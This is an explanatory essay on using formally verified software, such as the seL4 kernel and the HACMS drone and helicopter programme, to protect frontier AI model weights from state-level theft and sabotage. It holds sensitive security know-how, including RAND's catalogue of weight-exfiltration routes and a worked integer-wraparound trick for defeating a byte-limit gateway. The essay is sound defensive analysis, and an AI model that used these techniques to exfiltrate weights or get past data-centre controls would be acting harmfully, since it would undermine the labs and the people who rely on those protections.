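# Can Formally Verified Software Protect Frontier Model Weights and Training Infrastructure?

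## What must an AI lab protect, and where could verified software help?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. A small program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof and rejects the proof if any step fails. A proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas testing tries only some of the possible inputs. Specialists used to spend years on the proof for a few thousand lines of code, so they kept the method for small, critical programs. AI systems now write such proofs too, so it is reasonable to ask what verified software could do for the companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. These models are worth stealing, and by most accounts the companies' security falls well short of what they would need against a determined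 government.

### The weights

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training starts with a fixed structure, the architecture, and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are good. Anyone who copies the file of finished weights can run the model.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND explained why a thief who copies a model's weights gets most of their value. The thief avoids the data, research and enormous amount of computing needed to produce them. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. To use the copy, the thief needs the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computers to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part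 of one). The thief can also undo the safety training that the developer added before release, as Lisa Thiergart noted in *Security* (2025), a talk on data centres and model weights. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

Model weights are in one respect easier to protect than research ideas, because of their size. A weights file runs to terabytes, so nobody can memorise it or pass it on in conversation, and moving it out of a data centre unnoticed is hard, as the think tank IAPS argued in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), warned that some of the most valuable research ideas could leak through an overheard phone call.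 A stolen idea doesn't give the thief a working model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Software can guard the servers where researchers record their ideas, but it can't stop an engineer from talking about them, so the case for verified software is stronger for weights than for ideas.

### The machines around them

Protecting the file means protecting the many machines that hold it. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US standards institute NIST, divides an AI data centre into computing, storage, access and management zones.

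The computing zone contains host machines fitted with accelerators, specialised chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic of training. The accelerators keep weights and training data in fast memory beside the chip and exchange updates over high-speed internal networks that can link tens of thousands of accelerators. The storage zone holds the training data and the trained models. Staff log in through the access zone, which also takes in outside data and passes customers' requests to the models. Administrators configure and monitor everything else from the management zone, which also runs the schedulers, programs that assign jobs to machines.

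These machines run toolkits such as Nvidia's CUDA, libraries such as PyTorch, and the lab's own training code. Firmware, the software built into the hardware, runs beneath the operating system. Each server also has a small management controller that works independently of the operating system and can change how the server starts up. Guo and Tomlinson ranked attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to such a site, because malicious firmware can survive even when everything above it is reinstalled.

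The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, similarly noted in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) that one break-in can spread across a whole cluster through the management controllers. It also drew attention to checkpoints, the snapshots from which a long training run restarts after a fault. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, so a lab that secures the finished weights but leaves its checkpoints on ordinary storage has protected very little. FAI found that the common security standards were not designed for AI training. Five months later, Guo and Tomlinson still found no established standard for AI data centres.

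### Theft and sabotage

An attacker who copies a model breaks confidentiality, one who alters the data, code or weights breaks integrity, and one who stops the work breaks availability. RAND's 2024 report covered only the theft of weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, is meant to protect all three properties. It also extends the list of assets to research, software, model inputs (which an attacker could poison) and model outputs (which a rival could use to train an imitation).

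Thiergart argued in her 2025 talk for taking sabotage seriously. A rival state with models about as good as the leading American ones would gain less by stealing, but it could gain a great deal by delaying its competitor, especially once AI systems do most AI research and a few weeks' lead may be decisive. Even slow, hidden damage that makes a model underperform could waste enough time and computing power for a lab to lose its position.

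Such damage would be easy to mistake for ordinary hardware failure. Guo and Tomlinson observed that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. Some defective chips return wrong results without any error message. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can badly degrade a model's accuracy by flipping bits in a GPU's memory. A lab that notices sabotage can go back to an earlier checkpoint if it can tell which checkpoints are clean, but it cannot undo the theft of its weights.

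### Attackers and security levels

The protection a lab needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they have, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the corresponding class. Most later work uses this scale and the definitions below, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted unchanged.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the attack, at most |
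|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited training, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources |
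| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

RAND says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the attackers that level is meant to stop, but for SL5 it requires only a plausible claim that the system could do so. In 2024 it said that reaching SL5 was not yet possible. The experts it interviewed agreed on the lower levels but disagreed sharply on the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anybody, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

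In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues start from the SL5 attacker. They assume an effort comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of anything public and budgets of up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a lab approaching fully automated AI research, and the task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Proofs already have a small place in this scheme, since RAND's list of SL5 measures includes formal verification of key hardware components. RAND was more sceptical about software. It advised that from SL4 upwards, a lab should no longer trust software assurances at the points that matter most, and should build its critical security assumptions into hardware. RAND was presumably thinking of ordinary software, which is assured by testing and review. Still, anyone who proposes to defend weights with verified programs has to show why a proof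 deserves more trust than testing and review.

### Where a proof could enter

The realistic aim is to make a data centre's security depend on a few small components and to verify those, because nobody is going to verify all of it.

The trusted computing base of a security claim is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. Only a fault inside it can defeat the claim. In an AI cluster it can be very large, because accelerators, network cards and switches all have their own firmware.

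Isolation means that one component cannot read or change another's data except through permitted channels. A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer and isolates them from each other. An attacker who breaks out of one virtual machine may reach the others, a risk that Guo and Tomlinson flagged for AI data centres. A hypervisor can be small compared with the software it separates, which makes it attractive to verify.

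Confidential computing runs code in hardware-protected memory that even the machine's owner and its operating system are not supposed to be able to read. In attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which code it has loaded. A lab can combine the two by releasing the key to its encrypted weights only to a machine that attests to running approved code. Attestation is also useful for verified software, because a proof applies to one particular program and someone has to establish that this program is the one running. The hardware is still immature. Thiergart and colleagues noted that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on the host's main processor for part of this protection, and that vendors do not promise protection against physical attacks.

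RAND catalogued 38 ways an attacker could get access to model weights, in nine categories, and nearly all have real-world precedents. The first two columns below follow that catalogue. The third column, on what a proof could do against these attacks, is an inference from what a proof covers, which is the behaviour of a program on hardware that works as described.

| Category | Examples | Could a proof about software close it? |
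|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Unpatched flaws; zero-days (flaws the vendor does not yet know about) | Yes, within the verified components |
| Stolen credentials | Tricking staff; cracking passwords; raising the privileges of a stolen account | Illegitimate gains in privilege, yes; the theft itself, no |
| Undermining access control | Errors in login or encryption code; planted backdoors; stolen keys | Coding errors, yes; backdoors, if the specification excludes them; stolen keys, no |
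| Bypassing the defences | Wrong settings; less secure copies of the weights | Mostly no |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software; prompts that trigger code; imitating a model from its answers | Code flaws, yes; imitation, no, since it uses permitted outputs |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Side channels; wiretaps; reaching machines cut off from the internet | Rarely |
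| Physical access | Planted devices; break-ins; military seizure | No |
| Suppliers | Tampered equipment; malicious code in libraries | Library code, in part; equipment, no |
| People | Bribes; extortion; planted job candidates | No |

A side channel, in the sixth row, is a leak through timing, power use, emissions or shared hardware instead of through a program's outputs. A proof can address some timing leaks, those that depend on how a program is written, but it can't address a radio signal from a cable.

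On a generous count, about ten of the 38 attack routes exploit a flaw in program code, while twelve are purely physical or human. That looks discouraging for verified software, especially since RAND warned that strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for a gap in another, and an attacker with a billion dollars can try several at once.

The count understates how much software flaws matter, though, because they are the routes that attackers can use most cheaply and most often. RAND cited almost 30,000 critical vulnerabilities reported over a decade, and 21 high-severity ones in nine years in OpenSSL alone, the library that secures much of the internet's traffic. Defenders also have less time to respond. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on security at AI companies, reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed exploit shrank from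 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. Patching works badly at that speed, which makes it more valuable to use components that never had the flaw.

The other reason is that a proof can limit what an intruder gains after getting in by some other route. From SL3 upwards, RAND wants authorised staff to reach the weights only through a narrow software interface that makes copying them difficult and relies on as little code as possible. If that interface is formally verified, a bribed researcher can still misuse the access it grants, but cannot exploit a bug in it to copy all the weights. The attacker would have to find a way around the interface instead.

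### Where the labs stand

Labs publish little about their defences, so most of what is known comes from estimates based on a mix of private conversations, company statements and guesswork. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4, and that others were much further back. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a company-by-company commentary, guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and accepted Google DeepMind's statement that it had implemented SL2. It called xAI's claim that its security would stop a motivated attacker without state backing "very implausible".

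The 2026 estimates are a little higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap* called the companies' position "broadly equivalent" to SL3, and pointed to some SL4 measures in Anthropic's February risk report. For instance, Anthropic allowed only approved programs to run and limited how fast data could leave its network. But it enforced that limit in the network, whereas SL4 specifies hardware enforcement. The commentary also listed several lapses at Anthropic that spring, including a breach through a contractor's access.

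The most recent estimate comes from a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026, relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully" at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

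The objection is fair about the exact level, but it matters less for the comparison with a state attacker, because Anthropic had conceded that point. According to Faisal, the company described sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-day attacks, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards in an August risk report, and added that no other frontier developer could stop them either.

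## What does a proof about software guarantee?

Besides the narrow interface that RAND recommends, a lab would probably want to cap how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A program that enforces this cap can be a few lines long, which is short enough to prove correct by hand.

### A gateway that counts bytes

Suppose a gateway program controls the network line out of the cluster and may send at most B bytes in total. If the lab sets B to 4,000,000,000, a thief who got everything the gateway allows would have less than half a percent of a one-terabyte weights file. The gateway has to keep to this rule:

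sent ≤ B

Here *sent* is the number of bytes transmitted so far. A rule like this, which is true at the start and stays true after every step, is called an invariant.

When a message of length *len* arrives, the gateway has to decide whether it still fits. The obvious check is

sent + len ≤ B

and on paper it is right. But many programs store numbers in 32 bits, which can't hold anything above 4,294,967,295. A sum that passes this value starts again from zero, like the odometer of an old car. Say the gateway has sent 3,999,999,000 bytes, so that 1,000 remain, and a message of 300,000,000 bytes arrives. The true sum is 4,299,999,000. In 32-bit arithmetic the result is smaller by 2³², or 4,294,967,296, which leaves 5,031,704. That is far below B, so the message goes out. The counter now stands at 5,031,704 and nearly the whole allowance is available again. An attacker who can choose the message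 sizes can repeat the trick until the whole file is gone.

Testing could easily miss this. If B is four billion, the sum can wrap only when a message is at least 294,967,296 bytes long, so a tester could send a million smaller messages without triggering the error.

Moving one term to the other side removes the fault:

len ≤ B − sent

The proof takes one message at a time. At the start the gateway has sent nothing, so the counter is accurate and no greater than B. Suppose this is still true when a message arrives. Then B − sent is zero or more, so the subtraction cannot wrap. If len is larger than B − sent, the gateway refuses the message and nothing changes. Otherwise sent + len is at most B, which fits in 32 bits, so the addition cannot wrap either. In both cases the counter is still accurate and no greater than B when the next message arrives. The argument works for any number of messages,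 of any length and in any order.

The specification has to be about the bytes that actually left the gateway, so the proof has to track whether the counter is accurate. Even in the faulty gateway, the counter never exceeds B, because the program stores the same wrapped sum that passed the check. If the specification were only "the counter never exceeds B", someone could have proved the faulty program correct.

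The same problem occurs in real systems code. seL4 is a verified operating-system kernel, and its 16.0.0 release notes (July 2026) warn programmers about a common test for whether an address lies inside a block of memory. The test adds the block's size to its starting address. If the block reaches the top of a 32-bit memory, the sum wraps to zero and every address fails the test. Programmers can avoid this by comparing the address with the last address in the block instead.

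The proof of the repaired gateway still covers only that program and the line it controls. If a technician plugs in a second cable that bypasses the gateway, the weights can leave through that cable even though the theorem is still true. No specification of the gateway can prevent this. The proof also doesn't cover restarts, though a better specification could. If the counter is in ordinary memory, it resets to zero whenever the machine reboots, and the attacker gets a new allowance.

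### From specification to machine code

The gateway's proof also assumes that only the gateway changes the counter. Any other program that could write to the gateway's memory could reset the counter to zero, and the operating system has to prevent that. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) reports that about ten critical exploits for Linux appear each year.

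seL4 is far smaller, at 10,000 to 16,000 lines depending on the processor. It is a microkernel, a minimal operating-system core that does little more than separate programs and pass messages between them. Files, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. It can also act as a hypervisor and run whole Linux systems in virtual machines. Its developers finished the main proof on 29 July 2009, when they removed the last "sorry", which is the placeholder for a missing proof in Isabelle/HOL, the proof software they use.

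The proof links several descriptions of the same kernel. The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does and leaves out how. Under it come a detailed design and then the C code that programmers wrote, and Klein and colleagues (2009) proved both correct. The relation between the levels is refinement:

behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

In words, every behaviour of the code is a behaviour the specification allows. To prove this for a program that never stops, it is enough to compare single steps. Suppose a state *a* of the specification matches a state *c* of the code:

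if *a* matches *c* and the code can go from *c* to *c′*, then the specification can go from *a* to some *a′* that matches *c′*

So whatever the code does next, the specification has a corresponding step. Since the resulting states match again, the same argument applies to the step after that, as it did with the gateway's messages, and so covers runs of any length.

Refinement lets the code do less than the specification allows. A gateway that refuses every message satisfies sent ≤ B but is useless. To exclude it, the specification must also include a liveness property, which requires that certain things eventually happen. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes both kinds of proof for a quadcopter built under a US defence research programme. The engineers proved that the quadcopter drops any message that is malformed or unauthenticated. They also proved that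 any genuine, well-formed message will eventually have its effect on the motors once it reaches the quadcopter. They could not guarantee that messages arrive, because an enemy can always jam the radio.

A compiler must turn the C code into a binary before a processor can run it, and seL4's usual compiler, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines of unverified code. The C language is also ambiguous in places, so the compiler could give a line a different meaning from the one the proof assumes. GCC 14.2, for example, mistranslated one seL4 system call on RISC-V processors, according to the seL4 notes for version 16.0.0. For some processors, the developers have removed this risk from the kernel by using a separate set of tools to compare the finished binary with the C code and prove that the two mean the same. The compiler can then have bugs, provided it translated this kernel correctly.

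Refinement all the way from specification to code is called functional correctness. It implies that the kernel has no buffer overflows, null-pointer errors or uses of freed memory, because the specification allows none of them. According to the developers' own page, *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009.

### Integrity and confidentiality

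Functional correctness makes a kernel predictable, but its specification could still be bad. Heiser points out that no proof can fully settle whether a specification is good, because people's expectations are informal. The developers could, however, prove that this specification enforces particular security properties.

These proofs rely on seL4's system of access rights. A program can use an object, such as a stretch of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability for it, an unforgeable token that names the object and the permitted uses. The designer of a system sums up the capabilities in a policy stating which component may do what to which other component. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the seL4 team, explains two theorems about such policies. One of them, authority confinement, guarantees that no component will ever gain more rights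 than the policy predicts, however the system develops. The other is integrity. Write *s* for the state of the machine before component A runs, *s′* for the state afterwards, and W(A) for everything the policy lets A change. Then:

s′(x) = s(x) for every x outside W(A)

Whatever component A does, data it has no right to change stays the same. If A's only right over another component B is to send it messages, then outside itself A can change only B's message buffer and the record of whether B is waiting or running. This fills the gap in the gateway's proof, because nothing else can reset the counter as long as the policy gives no other component write access to the gateway's memory.

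Confidentiality is harder to define, because a component can learn a secret without reading it. It might notice, for example, that a request fails only when the secret has a certain value. The definition therefore compares two possible worlds. Imagine two machines that are identical except for the weights stored on them, and an observer, which is some other component running on both. Write s ≈ t when the states *s* and *t* of the two machines look the same to the observer:

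if s ≈ t, then s′ ≈ t′

where *s′* and *t′* are the states after each machine has run for one more step. In words, two states that look alike to the observer still look alike after the system runs. If that is true of every step, the observer can never work out which machine it is on, so it has learned nothing about the weights. This property is called noninterference.

Useful systems also need permitted flows. When the running component is allowed to send data to the observer, the theorem requires that the two states also agree on that component's data at the start, because a legitimate message may reveal it. The version proved for seL4, intransitive noninterference, can describe the arrangement a lab would want, in which the weights store may send data to the gateway and the gateway may send data to the network, but the store may not send data to the network directly. But the theorem doesn't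 limit what passes through a permitted channel. A model's answers depend on its weights, so the policy has to allow some flow from the weights to the outside, and noninterference doesn't distinguish a genuine answer from a piece of the weights file. The byte limit restricts that flow, and it needs its own proof.

Refinement preserves integrity but not necessarily confidentiality. Integrity is a condition on each run, so if it holds for every run the specification allows, it holds for every run of the code. Confidentiality depends on how two runs compare. Suppose a specification lets the gateway reject a bad message with any error number. Code that picks the number using the next few bits of a secret key satisfies the specification but leaks the key. Proving confidentiality for real code therefore requires removing this freedom from the specification wherever an observer could see the choice.

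The order in which programs run can leak information too, so seL4's theorem protects groups of programs called domains, each of which runs in time slots fixed in advance. It doesn't cover arbitrary pairs of programs. Until recently developers had to compile a single fixed schedule into the kernel, which was so rigid that few could use it. In June 2026 Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains most of the proofs, verified a version that can switch between schedules, for instance from longer slots while virtual machines start up to shorter ones afterwards.

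Another theorem covers availability, which means that one program can't take resources away from another. For example, the kernel never allocates memory for itself while running. When a program has the kernel create an object, the memory comes from that program's own supply, so a program can exhaust only its own memory.

### What the proofs assume

seL4's developers have always published a list of what they assume is correct without proof. In 2009 the list was the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the boot code, cache management, and the hardware. The compiler no longer has to be trusted on some processors, and *What the Proofs Assume* describes the other assumptions in detail.

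The proof assumes that some of the kernel's code is correct. In the Arm version, this includes about 340 lines of assembly, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel and put the machine into the consistent state from which the proof begins. The proof also assumes that the kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, including the one that stores recent address translations. People review this code by hand, and over the years they have found small defects in every category of it. The proof relies on human judgement in one other place. The hardware that translates addresses can affect how the kernel reads its own memory, and the developers proved a set of conditions that keep this harmless. They write that readers "have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions", because the proof checker can't check whether the set is complete.

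The proof assumes an ideal processor. The theorem no longer applies if the real chip has a design fault, or if someone has tampered with it or runs it outside its operating limits. The proof's model of the processor also leaves out how long operations take, so the confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing leaks, which depend mostly on the hardware.

For an AI cluster, the hardest assumption to meet concerns direct memory access (DMA). Many devices read and write memory without going through the processor, and a faulty or malicious one could overwrite the kernel. The proof assumes that there are no such devices or that all of them behave correctly. NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute where the kernel's developers then worked, listed "DMA disabled" as a restriction on the first confidentiality proof, along with a ban on interrupts from devices. But accelerators and fast network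 cards depend on DMA, and an attacker might replace their firmware.

Processors have a unit called an IOMMU that limits which memory each device can reach. seL4 can use it on Arm and x86, but seL4's *Verified Configurations*, the official list of what the proofs cover, states that no verified version takes it into account. Anyone who runs seL4 on a machine with accelerators today has a proof that programs can't break the isolation, but must rely on unverified kernel code and the IOMMU itself to stop the accelerators from breaking it.

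Isabelle/HOL could also have a bug that makes it accept a false proof. The developers consider this very unlikely, because only a small core of the software has to be right and a separate program can recheck the result. They advise worrying about hardware and boot code first.

### Which processors the proofs cover

Each proof applies to one configuration of the kernel, a processor type with a particular set of options. If a user turns on an unverified option, the proof no longer applies. The table shows the verification status at the end of 2026, combining the official list with Proofcraft's later results and seL4's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

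| Configuration | C code meets specification | Binary matches C code | Integrity | Confidentiality | Hosts virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in separate configurations, proved down to C |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time (MCS) | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No | No | No |
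| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Several cores, any processor | No | No | No | No | Unverified only |

The mixed-criticality systems (MCS) configuration can strictly limit each program's processor time, so that a critical task and a less important one can share a computer safely. Proofcraft is now extending the proof to 64-bit Arm.

The AArch64 result matters more for a data centre because it covers a kernel that can host virtual machines. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explained in the seL4 (2026) summit abstracts that the proof had to deal with data left in processor registers when the kernel switches between virtual machines. Now that confidentiality has been proved, the AArch64 kernel has the full set of security theorems down to the C code, though users still have to trust the compiler.

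Most AI servers have x86 processors, where seL4's proofs cover the least. The developers announced a proof of functional correctness for x86 in 2018, and its coverage has hardly grown since. It leaves out the fast path, an optimised route for the most common messages, and the processor features that run virtual machines. A lab would need those features because its accelerator software expects Linux. In July 2026 the developers fixed a critical flaw in this unverified code that let a malicious virtual machine, working with the program that manages it, run its own code inside the kernel. seL4's *Development Roadmap* lists no project to extend the x86 proofs.

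The other obstacle is that every verified configuration uses one core, while server processors have dozens. On a single core, nothing else executes while the kernel handles a request, so a proof can follow the kernel's steps in order. With several cores, another core may change the same memory between any two steps, and the proof has to cover every interleaving. seL4 has a multicore version, but developers have found ordinary bugs in it.

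They plan to avoid most of the problem by running a separate copy of seL4 on each core, with its own share of the memory. Each copy then behaves much like the single-core kernel they already verified. Work is under way, and the roadmap has it finishing in the third quarter of 2028, the year the SL5 Task Force hopes labs can start reaching SL5. Nvidia also sells AI servers with its own 64-bit Arm processors, which would avoid the x86 gap, but those processors have many cores too.

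Nobody can run an accelerator server on a fully verified kernel today. A lab could run a gateway on one, because counting bytes needs only one core and the lab can choose the processor. On 64-bit RISC-V, the kernel's security theorems could extend down to the binary. The gateway's network card would still use DMA, so the lab would have to trust the card and its driver, or verify the driver separately.

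### Weaker and narrower guarantees

Few programs have proofs as strong as seL4's. The strength of a guarantee depends on how much of the program's intended behaviour the proved property covers, and on how closely the program modelled in the proof matches the code that runs.

Memory safety is a modest but very useful property. A memory-safe program never reads or writes memory outside the areas it is allowed to use, and languages such as Rust enforce this for nearly all code written in them. Memory safety would have prevented Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL library that let attackers read secret keys from a server's memory. The quadcopter that Fisher and colleagues described had about 80,000 lines of code with this kind of assurance, several times the size of seL4. But the faulty gateway is memory-safe too. Its sum wraps without touching any memory it shouldn't, and a Rust program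 compiled in release mode with the default settings would wrap in the same way. Memory safety removes one of the most common ways to attack a system, but it does not prove that the gateway obeys the rule sent ≤ B.

A model checker is a program that can test a rule like that by working through every state a system can reach, usually in a simplified model of the design. Fisher and colleagues report that engineers at Amazon Web Services adopted model checking because their distributed systems had far too many states to test, and events that happen once in a million operations happen there every second. The method is automatic and good at finding errors in a design, but it can miss errors in the code where the model differs from it. For example, if the model of the gateway uses ordinary whole numbers, which never wrap, the model checker won't detect the faulty check.

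Solvers can work on the code's actual arithmetic by treating every bit of a number as a true-or-false variable and searching for values that make a formula true. The gateway has three 32-bit numbers, *sent*, *len* and B, so 96 variables are enough. The solver looks for values where the rule holds before a message and fails after it. It would find an example like the one above for the faulty check and report that none exists for the corrected one, ruling out a violation in all 2⁹⁶ combinations without anyone writing a proof. Automation like this works for small programs and limited properties. A kernel has far more state, and its parts depend on each other, so the seL4 team had to guide most of the proof by hand.

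AI has since made it practical to prove selected properties of the machine code of much larger programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. These proofs apply close to the hardware, as strong guarantees should, but they cover much less than a full specification of what each library does.

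Such proofs now exist for x86 as well. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents one that follows a Linux program on a 64-bit x86 processor from start to finish. The proof is about the program, so Linux stays in the trusted computing base. A kernel would be harder to verify because it also uses privileged instructions and memory hardware that ordinary programs never use directly. Still, the result suggests that the main obstacle to verifying an x86 kernel is finding someone to do the work.

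In the most ambitious of the recent proofs, *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove that the machine code of the main library of Signal, the messaging service, delivers the secrecy and authentication its protocol is supposed to provide. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read because the proof checker Lean has verified them. But the theorem also rests on about 26,000 lines that define what Signal should do and how the processor behaves, and Lean cannot check that these definitions are correct. Anyone relying on the result has to trust those lines or read them, and there are about twice as many of them as there are lines of code in the 64-bit Arm version of seL4.

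## How did verified systems fare against professional attackers?

Nobody can prove that a specification covers everything that matters, or that a real chip behaves like the one described in the proof. Developers can look for gaps of either kind by hiring a red team, professional attackers who try to break the finished system. Probably the most thorough public test of this kind took place from 2012 to 2017 in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It tested whether a small verified part of a vehicle's software can stay safe after an attacker has taken over the software next to it, which an AI lab would also want to know about its own systems.

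### The vehicles before the rebuild

For each pair of vehicles, the researchers developed their methods on an open one that anyone in the programme could examine, and engineers then applied the methods to a restricted one. The open aircraft was a hobby quadcopter, and the restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a two-tonne helicopter that can fly itself but has room for two pilots.

The red team came from the non-profit engineering company Draper Laboratory, the security firm Assured Information Security, and Oxford University. It began with the unmodified vehicles, and had six weeks with full access to them, their documents and their source code. Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme for DARPA, report that the team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The attackers could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator's commands, crash the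 operator's computer and then fly the quadcopter themselves.

The helicopter did no better. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues write in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team broke into it within an hour, through wrong settings and memory errors in third-party components. The attackers then moved from the mission computer to the flight control computer. Boeing's engineers had been confident that this could not happen, according to *HACMS*, a case study on DARPA's website.

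In the later tests, the attackers could know everything about a system, including how its designers had worked, but had no physical access to it. DARPA cared most about remote attacks because a single one can hit many vehicles at once. Everyone also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

### The rebuilt quadcopter

A team led by the avionics company Rockwell Collins, now part of Collins Aerospace, had 16 months to make the quadcopter secure. The engineers fitted a slightly more powerful processor, split the single block of software into components, and rewrote most of it in Ivory, a language that the software company Galois created for the programme. DARPA says they rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines. Ivory compiles to C but leaves out the features of C that cause memory errors. For example, it has no null pointers or pointer arithmetic, and every array has a fixed length. The new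 quadcopter could do almost everything the old one could, although only about 80% of its satellite navigation was ready.

The red team then had another six weeks to disrupt the quadcopter by radio, again with all the code and documents, and failed. A penetration tester at DARPA said the quadcopter was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

The proofs alone can't explain the large improvement over the first test. The original quadcopter's radio link had no encryption, so ordinary authentication would probably have stopped the first hijacking. The engineers changed the encryption, programming language, structure and level of proof together, so the test could not separate their effects. An unverified quadcopter with the same encryption and division into components would have made a better comparison, but none of these accounts of HACMS mentions one.

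### Attackers who start inside

The second phase was a harder test and matters most for a data centre. The engineers gave the quadcopter two computers, as the helicopter had. The flight computer kept it stable, while the mission computer talked to the ground station and followed the flight plan. The mission computer ran the seL4 microkernel with two partitions. One held the critical code, including everything that handled messages from the ground. The other held Linux and a camera program that nobody had verified. The engineers included this program because designers can rarely replace all the software on a real system.

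The red team first tried to break in from outside and failed again. It then received root access (full administrator rights) to the Linux partition, so it could run any code there. The partition also had direct access to camera and Wi-Fi hardware. After six weeks, the attackers had not escaped the partition or disturbed the vehicle. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and wrecked the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying.

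Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter similarly, and the red team could not get out of the camera partition there either. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

An AI lab could easily end up in this position, because its training software runs on Linux and is far too large to verify. The lab should expect that an attacker will one day have root access to a machine that talks to its verified gateway. The second phase is evidence that skilled attackers can be contained at that point. But those attackers were mostly trying to interfere with the flight, whereas a thief wants to get data out. The test did cover confidentiality, since the designers required the aircraft's encryption keys to stay secret. However, seL4's proof did not cover timing leaks, which a partition can use to pass on information without disturbing anything.

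In the third phase, the attackers played a dishonest maintenance worker and a supplier whose camera arrived with malicious software installed. The defenders had added geofencing, a monitor that overrides other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area.

The programme ended with two attacks on the helicopter in flight. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how the helicopter took off from Mesa, Arizona, in February 2017 and flew its course by itself, with a safety pilot on board who never touched the controls. One attack came from a device plugged into the USB socket normally used to store flight data. According to McKenna (2017), in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, the virus would have spread through the original software from the data-logging program to the camera program and made the camera stow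 itself. The helicopter can use its camera for guidance, for instance to circle a point on the ground, so the crew would have had to abandon the mission. The other attack began in the camera software and tried to change the route to take the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace.

Both attacks failed against the rebuilt software. The logging program and the camera program now each had their own partition and copy of Linux, and the USB virus could not get past the logging program.

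The six-week tests are stronger evidence than the flight that followed, although the flight got most of the publicity. The attackers in those tests could try anything the rules allowed, whereas the red team had prepared its attacks for the flight in advance and the engineers knew which attacks to expect.

### What was proved and what was not

DARPA writes that the red team was "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the helicopter's camera partition. This overstates what anyone had proved. The vehicles combined software of very different quality:

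| Part | How far the developers had assured it | What an attacker could do after taking it over |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, on the mission computers | Proved correct, but not in every configuration | Control everything on that computer |
| eChronos, the operating system of the quadcopter's flight computer | Formally verified | Control the flight |
| VxWorks, the operating system of the helicopter's flight computer | Commercial product without a proof | Control the flight |
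| The helicopter's geofencing | Proved correct | Remove the limit on where it flies |
| Encryption, ground communication and mission management | Written in Ivory, so memory-safe, but not proved correct | Send commands to the flight computer |
| Network software | Ordinary C code | Alter messages, which the encryption would reveal |
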